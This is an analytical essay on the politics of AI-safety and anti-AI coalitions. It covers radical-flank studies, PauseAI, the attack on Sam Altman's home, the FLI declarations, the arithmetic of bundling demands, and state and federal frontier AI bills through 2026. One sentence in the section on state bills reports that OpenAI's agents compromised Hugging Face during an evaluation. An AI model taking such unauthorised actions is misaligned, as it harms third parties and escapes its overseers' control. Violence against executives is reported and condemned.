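*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with a total of 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read a fixed description of a moderate group and a description of a second group in the same movement, whose tactics and aims varied. When the second group used tactics such as property destruction or violence, participants saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. Radical aims alone did not have this effect,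 which suggests that a demand to ban superintelligence may not, by itself, make testing rules look moderate.

An earlier set of six experiments, *The activist's dilemma* by Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), found that people support a movement less when its protesters do things like block highways or vandalize property. In five of the six experiments, participants also became less supportive of the movement's central cause. The two papers are compatible because a militant group can lose support for itself and for the cause while the moderate group beside it gains support.

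If this carries over to AI, PauseAI might benefit from Pull the Plug's stunts as long as the public sees two separate groups, but suffer from them if the public sees one movement. Separate names and sign-up pages help a little, and separate marches help more because a joint march blurs the distinction. But participants in the 2022 experiments were given descriptions of both groups, while someone who sees a short news clip of a protest may never learn who organized it.

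The distinction was especially hard to maintain after April 10, 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in, and reportedly found a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about extinction risk and reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public Discord chat forum. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

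PauseAI's leaders had refused to let two activists carry out illegal direct action, and the two went on to found a more militant group, Stop AI, according to PauseAI's account in Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Reporters questioned both groups anyway. In Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against confusing people who want to destroy technology violently with people who want regulation or a pause. The two are easy to confuse. The suspect shared PauseAI's fear and had used its forum, so PauseAI could hardly expect to look better by comparison. Nobody seems to have measured how the attack affected PauseAI's support.

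Transformer argued that a broad movement would make such attacks less likely by giving angry people something useful to do, and noted that decades of climate activism have led to little violence against oil executives. That is plausible, but the man arrested for the attack had already joined the forum of an organization that held legal protests, and this had not satisfied him.

In a milder case, the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction risk, distanced itself from an employee's rhetoric. It had hired John Sherman, a former television producer, as its director of public engagement. A little over two weeks later it parted ways with him, after podcast clips surfaced in which he said people should respond to the AI race by going to the companies' labs and burning them down. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably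 want to shut the race down. The center said the connotations of such statements did not reflect its values.

Sherman's main concern is extinction, and he now wants the movement to "run full speed ahead" toward parents and people who worry about data centers. Both Sherman's remark and, apparently, the attack on Altman's home came from people who feared extinction, which is relevant to extinction-risk advocates who avoid broad coalitions because the allies might be too angry. Other opponents of AI also have a violent fringe. In the same month as that attack, someone protesting against data center plans fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis politician, according to the Guardian. A narrow coalition would have kept out militants who oppose data centers but not those who fear extinction, because the belief that AI is about to kill everyone is itself a motive for desperate acts.

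## Shared declarations and the bundling of demands

PauseAI and Pull the Plug could march together in London without agreeing on a text, but groups that issue a joint declaration have to agree on its wording. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, has since published a statement with a single demand, in October 2025, and a declaration of 33 principles, in March 2026. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice signed both.

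### One demand, many reasons

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead. In a short introduction, the institute gives signers several reasons to choose from. Superintelligence might make people economically obsolete, take away their freedom or dignity, endanger national security or even cause human extinction. The institute also praises innovative AI tools, so people who like AI can sign too.

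This approach attracted people who agree on little else. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Bannon as a signer, and The National adds Rice and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* calls the signers the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. More than 71,000 people have since signed, including 5,000 whom the campaign group Ekō signed up.

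The statement leaves out almost everything that would divide these people. It doesn't specify who would enforce the prohibition, how close to superintelligence a company could get before breaking it, or what to do if China refused to join.

### Sorting the 33 principles

The institute drafted its longer text at several workshops, then invited about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans in January 2026 to ratify it. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), an extract from The Verge, nobody knew who else was coming until they walked into the room, where church leaders sat next to union representatives. The guest list in the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), the version on the meeting's website, includes people from MIRI, PauseAI's American branch, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and the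 conservative Heritage Foundation.

By a later count, 908 people and 313 organizations had signed the final text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The organizations include PauseAI and ControlAI, but also the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the American Federation of Teachers. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* reported 34 principles, perhaps because the version on the meeting's website printed one twice.

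Six of the 33 principles are clearly about humans losing control of AI. The table sorts them under the declaration's own headings.

| Heading | Principles | About loss of control | Examples of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping Humans in Charge | 7 | 6 | Honesty about what a system can do |
| Avoiding Concentration of Power | 6 | 0 or 1 | No monopolies, no bailouts |
| Protecting the Human Experience | 7 | 0 | Labels on AI-generated content, no addictive chatbots |
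| Human Agency and Liberty | 6 | 0 | No legal personhood for AI, rights over personal data |
| Responsibility and Accountability for AI Companies | 7 | 0 | Developers' liability, professional duties |
| Total | 33 | 6 or 7 | |

The doubtful case is a principle against using AI in ways that irreversibly limit humanity's future options. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would limit those options, but so would a dictator using AI surveillance. The principle on independent safety standards could arguably be counted too. On any reasonable count, at least three-quarters of the declaration is about something else.

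Three of the control principles would seriously restrict frontier companies. One repeats the prohibition on superintelligence, another forbids systems designed to replicate or improve themselves, and a third requires independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system that might be hard to control. The review would come before development, so it would cover training, unlike the safety condition in Sanders's data center bill.

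The declaration's prohibition is slightly weaker than the one in the 2025 statement. It requires scientists to agree only that superintelligence *can* be developed safely, while the statement requires them to agree that it *will* be. Scientists might believe that a careful laboratory could develop it safely and still expect the actual companies to be careless.

Signers agree only with the "spirit" of the 33 principles, so signing does not commit them to every one. The preamble, which criticizes a "race to replace" humans, is the institute's own. Project Liberty Institute signed with a note that some provisions on liability and competition would need more work. Ekō then took the declaration to the public, hoping for a million signatures. Its petition page, *Pro Human Declaration*, blames "tech billionaires" such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman and asks people to endorse the five headings, but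 does not mention superintelligence.

### The Assembly and the Coalition

On September 15, 2026, the Future of Life Institute held a Pro-Human Assembly in a Washington ballroom. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reported an audience of nearly 300. The announced speakers included lawmakers from both parties, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, and the heads of the AFL-CIO, the teachers' union and SAG-AFTRA.

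Senator Bernie Sanders asked President Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon spoke next and told the audience, "We're not doomers." He wanted to cut China off from American chips and send every Chinese national working in the labs back to the mainland. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bannon also thought Congress would take too long and called for executive action instead. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that most speakers agreed that stronger safeguards were needed but not on what those should be.

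Il Foglio's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon join forces against the "tech oligarchs"* (2026) reports that Sanders's spokesperson ruled out sharing the stage with Bannon and said the two were not coordinating. Their policies on China aren't strictly incompatible, since the United States could withhold chips until China signed a treaty. But Bannon wanted a quarantine, and a treaty that each country could verify would require far more contact between the two countries.

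More than 50 organizations launched the Pro-Human AI Coalition on the same day. Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) describes members from technology, investment and philanthropy as well as campaigning. The coalition's five workstreams are:

- coordinating state, federal and international AI policy
- designing a "pro-human AI stack", meaning the architecture for AI systems that are safe, open and fair
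- helping countries other than the United States and China work together
- developing campaign messages that move people from concern to action
- creating demand and incentives for better AI products

None of the coalition's descriptions of this work mentions superintelligence or extinction, and two of the workstreams promote kinds of AI the coalition approves of. If "open" means that anyone may download a model, many extinction-risk advocates would object to open frontier AI, because no one can recall a model after its release.

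It is too early to call this movement capture. The Future of Life Institute helped found the coalition, holds one of the five seats on its steering committee, and has said since 2025 that it wants controllable AI tools. The coalition could still take up a prohibition in its policy workstream, but a group that joined to stop superintelligence would have to push for one while working with partners who want to build something.

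Other campaigners have kept to a single demand. In October 2026 the Center for AI Safety backed Team Human, a campaign in which online video creators with more than 300 million subscribers combined asked their audiences to sign a two-sentence call for a global slowdown through international agreements.

### What a package costs in support

A coalition can be broad because its members have many reasons for one demand, or because it puts many demands in one package. Some arithmetic shows how differently these work. Suppose that 70% of people accept each of five demands, that their views on the five are independent, and that they support a package only if they accept everything in it. The share who support the package is

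0.7⁵ ≈ 17%.

Now suppose that there is one demand and five worries that might lead someone to support it. Each worry troubles 70% of people, again independently, and any one of them is enough. Only people with none of the worries refuse, so support is

1 − 0.3⁵ ≈ 99.8%.

With 33 demands instead of five, fewer than one person in 100,000 would accept the whole package.

These figures are not forecasts, because the assumptions are unrealistic. Views on AI are correlated, for example, so someone who distrusts technology companies will probably accept most proposed restrictions on them. People also care more about some demands than others, and will often put up with one they dislike. But a worry may not be enough to win someone over. A person afraid of losing a job to AI might prefer a tax on automation to a prohibition. The table changes one assumption at a time.

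| Assumption | Package of five demands | One demand, five reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Independent views, no tolerance | 17% | 99.8% |
| Half of people accept or reject all five together | 43% | 85% |
| Everyone accepts or rejects all five together | 70% | 70% |
| People tolerate one demand they dislike | 53% | 99.8% |
| Only a third of dislikes are dealbreakers | 59% | 99.8% |
| Each worry wins over 3 in 10 of those who have it | 17% | 69% |

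The advantage of the single demand shrinks under most of these changes and disappears when views are perfectly correlated. It reverses only if people's worries rarely lead them to the demand. Even if only a third of dislikes are dealbreakers, so that each demand drives away 10% of people instead of 30%, a list of 33 demands would keep only 3%.

The New Orleans meeting avoided this problem by choosing principles that hardly anyone there disliked. According to AIChief's *AI's political resistance rises*, a summary of The Verge's reporting, 94% of attendees approved of even the least popular position in the declaration. If their views on each position had been independent of their views on the others, perhaps as few as 13% would have accepted all 33. The group still ratified the text, so members' objections must have overlapped or been mild enough to tolerate.

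Ordinary voters also seem to tolerate a good deal of bundling. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) asked 1,004 likely American voters in February to choose between pairs of opposing statements. On separate questions, 77% chose human control over giving AI more independence, 73% chose protecting children and relationships, 72% chose making companies responsible for harm, and 69% chose preventing monopolies and sharing the benefits. If those views were independent, 28% would have chosen all four. But when the poll combined these aims with strong privacy rights in one vision for AI, 80% preferred it to fast progress with few rules.

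Correlation can't fully explain that result, because if people supported a package only when they supported every part, it could never be more popular than its least popular part. At least 11% of the voters must have chosen the combined vision without choosing the statement against monopolies. They apparently cared more about the rest of the vision, or disliked the alternative more.

That alternative made the package look good, however. A voter who wanted only child protection could not choose a shorter list, whereas a legislator can usually amend a bill. The combined vision also left out superintelligence. When the pollsters asked about the prohibition separately, 69% agreed and 9% disagreed, the lowest agreement the institute reported for any single principle. Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports an earlier poll that found 64% agreement with the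 2025 statement. These are large majorities, but far below 99.8%. The simple model would predict 69% if each worry persuaded about three in ten of the people who had it.

### What allies want in return

MIRI argues in *Keep the Coalition Large* that "nothing should be packaged with the survival of humanity." The essay replies to people who think a general anti-AI message would be simpler. Because MIRI considers a ban on superintelligence extraordinarily urgent, it wants supporters with every possible view on AI art, drone warfare, self-driving cars and AI in schools. It encourages people to work on those issues too, but separately. MIRI argues that a coalition would not survive if everyone had to agree on a long list of loosely related questions before cooperating.

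MIRI compares this to the Cold War. The Soviet bloc and the West each considered the other a terrible threat, but they treated nuclear war as a different kind of danger. They set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow and cooperated on nonproliferation without resolving their conflict. By the same reasoning, a socialist and a nationalist should be able to oppose superintelligence together while disagreeing about everything else.

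The comparison with Cold War nuclear agreements works well for people who already fear superintelligence. Both sides in the Cold War feared nuclear war and wanted the other to show restraint, so both gained from an agreement. A teachers' union that thinks superintelligence is unlikely would gain much less from a ban on it. The union might sign a statement, which takes almost no effort, but it has little reason to have its lobbyists work on the issue.

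The AFL-CIO Tech Institute attached a supplement to the declaration with its own eight demands, including a voice for workers in AI research and the AFL-CIO's familiar priorities, bargaining rights and copyright. The Institute also insisted that AI adoption was not inevitable and that the technology had limitations. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, spoke at the Assembly and has her own priorities. In an interview for Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, she rejected trading a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act for a bad AI law.

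MIRI's argument is therefore stronger for gathering signatures than for sustaining a long campaign. Still, allies can help each other without bundling their demands. An extinction-risk group could testify for a child-safety bill one month and ask the bill's sponsors to support a ban on superintelligence the next. Only two groups have to agree to such a trade, while a package has to be acceptable to everyone in the coalition. A group with money can also offer publicity. Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, reports that around the time of the declaration, the Future of Life Institute started an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in five states, aimed at people already feeling AI's effects.

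Trades also have drawbacks. An organization that supports a copyright bill can no longer claim to be neutral on copyright, and some of its members may leave. ControlAI's insistence that its ban is "not about AI in general" would be less convincing if it regularly lobbied for other restrictions in exchange for votes.

MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended the New Orleans meeting and signed the declaration, which includes the prohibition on superintelligence as one of 33 items. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing should be packaged with human survival. In MIRI's defense, the declaration doesn't require anyone to accept the other principles before working to prohibit superintelligence. People who dislike the long list can still sign the one-demand statement, so publishing both texts avoids much of the problem with bundling. Legislators voting on a single bill that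 contains every demand don't have that choice.

### When allies mean different things

The AI researcher Andrew Critch coined the term *conflationary alliance* in a 2023 essay about the word "consciousness". Critch had asked about 30 people what they meant by it and got many different answers, yet people with different answers could still join in insisting that consciousness mattered. Such an alliance forms around a word that its members use in different senses. They have a reason to leave the word vague, because a clear definition would show some of them that they had been supporting something else.

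Alliances run into trouble when allies have different goals and a shared word hides the difference. The 2025 statement does not have this problem, at least in its main demand, because its signers know that their reasons differ and share a reasonably clear idea of what they oppose. One way to check for the problem is to replace the shared word with what each ally means by it, then ask whether the others would still sign.

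"Safe" works only moderately well as a shared demand because groups use it to mean different things. Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, told Axios before the Assembly that elected officials should "make safety as important as innovation". Her example of a solution was an agreement with Microsoft that keeps students' data out of AI training and gives teachers more information about the technology. For Garcia, a safe chatbot is one that doesn't endanger a child. MIRI's main concern is whether an AI system might kill everyone.

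Most extinction-risk advocates would support privacy for students and tests of whether chatbots encourage suicide. But a parent who wants those tests may not want to stop the training of a more powerful model that is always kind to children. A politician could promise "AI safety" to both groups, deliver only the tests, and truthfully claim to have kept the promise. The 2025 statement also uses the word "safely", but only in the condition for lifting the prohibition, so signers can put off arguing about what it means until someone proposes to lift it.

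"Pro-human" is even vaguer, because few people would say they are against humans. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, describes the movement as an "immune response" to companies racing to replace people. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies takes "pro-human" to mean protecting the family from a "transhumanist project" of Silicon Valley and the federal government. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute puts work at the center of human dignity, while Ekō complains about billionaires. In The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a conservative columnist shares Sanders's fears about jobs and privacy but, believing in limited government, expects to disagree with him about solutions.

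The 33 principles were partly an attempt to define the word, which makes bundling more defensible. A coalition that lists its demands finds out earlier who objects to them. Disagreements can otherwise stay hidden for years. But some of the principles are nearly as vague as the slogan. Sanders and Bannon could both support "Shared Prosperity", which requires only that people share broadly in the benefits of AI, but they might well disagree over a proposed tax.

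The principles also don't cover whether people should use technology to change human beings. Transhumanists think they should, and some of the earliest people to worry about extinction from AI were transhumanists who hoped safe AI would one day extend lives and enhance minds. Although the preamble criticizes a "fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity, a transhumanist could sign the principles beside Toscano, who regards transhumanism as the enemy.

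## Working together on legislation and elections

Signers of a declaration can leave words like "pro-human" vague because nobody has to enforce it. Legislators have to decide which companies a law binds and what happens to those that break it, and they usually have to make deals to get the votes. Extinction-risk advocates and their allies have backed state bills on frontier AI, fought federal bills that would override state laws, and spent money on elections. In Congress, they have so far been much better at defeating bills than at passing them.

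### State bills on frontier AI

State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the compute limit MIRI proposes. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack that caused at least $500 million of damage. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, endorsed it, although it did not address digital replicas, pay or training data.

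Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was being used for high-stakes decisions. An AI ethics researcher could have raised the same objections to the bill's narrow scope, which extinction-risk advocates had wanted.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's milder successor bill. It requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. They must also report safety incidents within 15 days or pay penalties of up to $1 million, according to the Hindustan Times. Anthropic supported the bill, and no other leading AI company has fully supported any major frontier AI bill.

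In December 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, sponsored by state assemblyman Alex Bores. Its transparency rules are essentially the same as California's, except that it requires faster reports and imposes larger fines, according to Bullock (2026) in *Congress Should Do Something*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI. The main duties in both laws apply only to companies that train models using more than 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million.

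None of the three bills seems to have taken up the separate concerns of the allies who supported it. Encode, a youth-led group that has also worked on laws against AI-generated images of child abuse, supported all three, but none contains a rule about such images. Both California bills proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, which is the nearest thing to a concession. One of the bills' co-sponsors, Economic Security California Action, also campaigns against monopolies. But CalCompute would give more people access to AI, so it hardly counts as a general restriction.

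Opponents changed SB 53 and the RAISE Act more than allies did. The Hindustan Times reports that the laws would have had higher penalties and exposed companies to more liability if groups such as Leading the Future had not resisted them. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections, and its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. SB 53, the California law, did not apply when OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face in July 2026, because the agents were in an evaluation designed to provoke bad behavior.

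Utah's HB 286 combined AI safety with child protection. The bill, by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required the largest developers to publish a safety plan, and a child protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that minors were likely to use. It passed a House committee without dissent, but then the White House told Utah's senators that it was "unfixable" and the bill died, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The child protection requirement broadened the bill's subject, but the bill still covered only companies training models above 10^26 FLOP. The bill doesn't seem to have hurt Fiefia, who beat a sitting state senator in a June primary with 69.5% of the vote.

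### How the 2025 moratorium failed

Congress can override state laws on AI. In 2025, Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on such laws into a budget bill. According to Bullock, it would have overridden all state laws specifically about AI and replaced them with "essentially nothing". On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

Almost every group critical of AI had a state law it wanted to keep or hoped to pass. Musicians had a Tennessee law against AI imitations of their voices. Child-safety groups wanted rules for chatbots, unions wanted limits on automated management, and safety groups had bills under debate in California and New York. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* also lists state lawmakers and attorneys general among the opponents of preemption, which would have taken away their power to write and enforce such laws.

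These groups didn't need a common program, because removing the moratorium left the law as it was. Suppose five groups each value one state law. A moratorium takes away all five laws and gives nothing back, so every group opposes it, even if it thinks the other four laws are foolish. Now suppose Congress offers a strong federal version of one law in return for blocking the other four. One group gains and four lose, and the group that gains has to choose between the deal and its allies.

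Congress can also divide such a coalition by exempting only some of the laws it is defending. Two days before the vote, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's champion, to shorten it to five years and exempt certain laws that protect children and performers, but not frontier safety laws. Blackburn backed out the next day. The moratorium was then so clearly lost that Cruz also voted to remove it, so not all of the 99 senators who voted for removal had been against it.

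Extinction-risk advocates contributed little to this victory. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht credits popular opposition that reached senators through Bannon and Blackburn, and considers PauseAI's part tiny by comparison. He thinks senators took the opposition seriously because it was clearly spontaneous. If he is right, the frontier bills in California and New York survived mostly because people outside the extinction-risk movement were angry about other issues.

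The safety groups also had reason to expect to need these allies again, and a group that abandoned them in one fight over state AI laws could hardly count on their help in the next. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that by November 2025 Republican lawmakers were looking for another way to block these laws. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

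### The deal in the Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, the kind of deal that divides a coalition trying to block legislation. It was a 269-page discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities.

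Safety groups stood to gain a good deal. Frontier developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, would have received $100 million a year and the power to write detailed rules. Bullock explains that this power matters because state laws have weaknesses a federal agency could address. Elon Musk's xAI complies with California's law by publishing a minimal framework, and the state has no realistic way to demand more. A new Illinois law requires audits, but the companies choose and pay the auditors, so auditors have reason to compete for business by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors and set minimum standards for audits.

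In return, states would have been barred for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, including its training, fine-tuning and testing before release. Bullock expects that courts would have read this broadly because of an earlier Supreme Court case about slaughterhouses. Federal law prevented states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, so California instead banned the sale of meat from mistreated pigs. The Court held that federal law overrode the ban because in practice it regulated how slaughterhouses operate. By the same reasoning, a state law on how chatbots talk to children might be overridden if companies could comply only by training their models differently.

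The draft would almost certainly have overridden a Texas law against developing AI that impersonates a child in sexual conversations. It would also have overridden a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, which copyright holders can use. So AI safety groups would have gained federal rules for frontier AI, while child-safety groups and artists would have lost state laws and received little in return.

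Those allies objected at once. The consumer group Public Citizen called the draft "disastrous" in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*. Issue One complained in *Concerning New AI Bill Would Harm Our Children and Democracy* that the draft would stop states from regulating AI without providing strong federal protections instead. Within two weeks, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states had signed a letter against the freeze. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

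Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), perhaps the most prominent safety advocacy group in Washington, sided with the allies. MacKenzie reports for the group in *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* that its president, former congressman Brad Carson, objected that the draft would turn the floor of state laws into a federal ceiling. ARI, Encode, Public Citizen and others had already spent a month gathering petitions against preemption in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, and that week ARI also began advertising there. One advertisement ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht complains that the campaign ignored the draft's safety benefits and linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings.

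### Did the allies rule out a deal?

Leicht liked the draft and blames its rejection on two bets that safety groups had made. One was that public concern about AI would grow and waiting would get them a better law. The other was their alliance against the moratorium. Most members of that alliance, such as unions, child-safety groups and populists, would never accept a deal that gave up state laws for rules on frontier safety alone. Leicht calls neither bet unreasonable and doubts that the bill would have passed anyway. Leicht worries more about politicians who care about frontier safety but disagree with the coalition about copyright or privacy, because they have now seen that an unusual compromise can bring hostile advertising.

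ARI's own statements give this charge some support. In its press release about the draft, ARI named artists, civil rights and children as the interests at stake and did not mention catastrophic risk. A petition drive that began a month before the draft came out also suggests ARI had decided about preemption before it knew exactly what safety groups would get in return.

But ARI might well have opposed the draft even without allies to consider, because there were good reasons to reject it on safety grounds alone. Bullock thought its frontier rules were the best anyone had proposed in Congress, but still concluded that the draft would do more harm than good as written. The state laws were meant as a foundation for stronger ones, and the draft would have blocked new state laws on AI development until 2029, while the systems became more dangerous. One safety group objected that the plan did too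 little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Bullock also predicted that most of the safety community would support or tolerate preemption if it removed only the state frontier laws that the federal rules replaced. Trahan and Obernolte soon tested that prediction by introducing the frontier rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. They left education, research and cybersecurity to other bills. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office explains that states could impose no new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits or incident reporting. States would keep their laws protecting minors and their rules for businesses and people who use AI. The bill also let the Commerce Department suspend a model that posed an imminent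 catastrophic risk. Unlike the safety condition in Sanders's data center bill, that power covered training and internal use as well as release.

Several critics changed their minds. Encode, which had joined ARI's petition campaign, called the new bill "very much a step in the right direction", according to *What They're Saying* from Lori Trahan's office. Bullock called it by far the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere. Public Knowledge, a consumer group with no special interest in extinction risk, had opposed the June draft because its preemption was too broad, but now backed the bill, according to the office's *ICYMI*. A sponsor chose these quotations, so they leave out anyone who was still unhappy.

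Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was among the groups unhappy with the FRONTIER Act. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI's Carson pointed out that state laws would lapse immediately, while the federal system of auditors would take years to build. Carson also objected that preemption no longer had an end date, that whistleblowers had no way to report violations, and that developers would decide for themselves whether a dangerous model's benefits justified releasing it. Most of these objections are about frontier safety, but ARI also worried that courts might apply the preemption clause to laws protecting patients and consumers.

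On November 19, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan changed the bill again. Under the new version, any state law more protective than the federal one would remain in force.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | Federal rules in return | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | All AI-specific laws, for ten years | None | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits | ARI, Public Citizen, Issue One and Public Knowledge opposed it |
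| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date | The same, plus emergency suspension of models | Public Knowledge backed it, Encode welcomed it, ARI wanted changes |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Only laws less protective than the federal one | Similar | Obernolte has not signed on |

Commitments to allies ruled out a preemption deal that gave up the allies' laws, but evidently not every deal that included preemption. Public Knowledge could accept the July bill because it took nothing away from consumer groups, so the bill can't show what safety groups would do if a very good frontier law required a sacrifice from their allies. Leicht's charge is about that harder choice, and it may well be right about it.

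Waiting also looks like a better choice than it did in June, at least on paper. By December, Congress had three serious frontier bills before it, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) point out in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none would override stronger state laws. But Obernolte and the industry wanted preemption from the trade, and the revised bill no longer offers them much of it. In October, the technology analyst Adam Thierer had already predicted that there would be no national framework without preemption of state frontier laws. Waiting will have been worthwhile only if one of the stronger bills passes before it is needed.

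### Bills after Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic less than a week before the Pro-Human Assembly of September 15, 2026. He said on prime-time television that many at the company believed AI could "kill us all" by the end of the decade. Another leading scientist at Anthropic put the chance of extinction above 10%. Within days, the Democratic leaders of both houses called for urgent action, while the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, warned that hasty rules would make the US lose the race to China. Trump called the risks a "hoax".

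Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with the heads of the leading AI companies on September 29. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

The most drastic proposal was a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence outright, as MIRI and ControlAI had been demanding. By October, the ban was a "radical position that is nevertheless gaining traction", according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

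A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would require developers to submit models for government testing. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, was negotiating with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would reportedly let the government ask a court to block a model's release.

Carson, who also co-founded the campaign group Public First Action, told the Hindustan Times that to win votes from both parties, advocates might have to compromise on how easily the government could shut down an errant model. They might also have to compromise, he said, on whether a bill should cover only existential risks or also matters such as liability and children's chatbots. This second question is also a choice between a narrow and a broad coalition. Carson raised these possible compromises even though the group he heads had fiercely defended its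 allies' laws in June.

It isn't obvious which way the second compromise should go. Leaving out liability would remove something companies dislike, but also a reason for consumer groups to lobby for the bill. Leaving out child safety might lose votes on the right. Hawley said in March that child safety was the most immediate issue, and a bill without it would give a senator like him less to show voters.

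The three bills under discussion in early December mostly address frontier AI. One is the revised FRONTIER Act. Another, the MONITOR Act from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, is stronger still. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. It would also let the federal testing center limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow the center to ban fully automated AI research.

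More than 1,200 AI company employees had asked for similar pacing that summer. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended harm that their models cause to other people, which serves both sides of the coalition. But most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

Any of these bills would need Republican votes to pass. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate when the new Congress meets in January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even a united Democratic party would be four short. Trump "has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry", according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each house, including 11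 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

Obernolte hoped to pass the summer bill before the new Congress arrived, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Many Democrats considered that version unacceptable because of its preemption clause. The old blocking coalition might therefore have to act again, against a bill that some of its members had praised.

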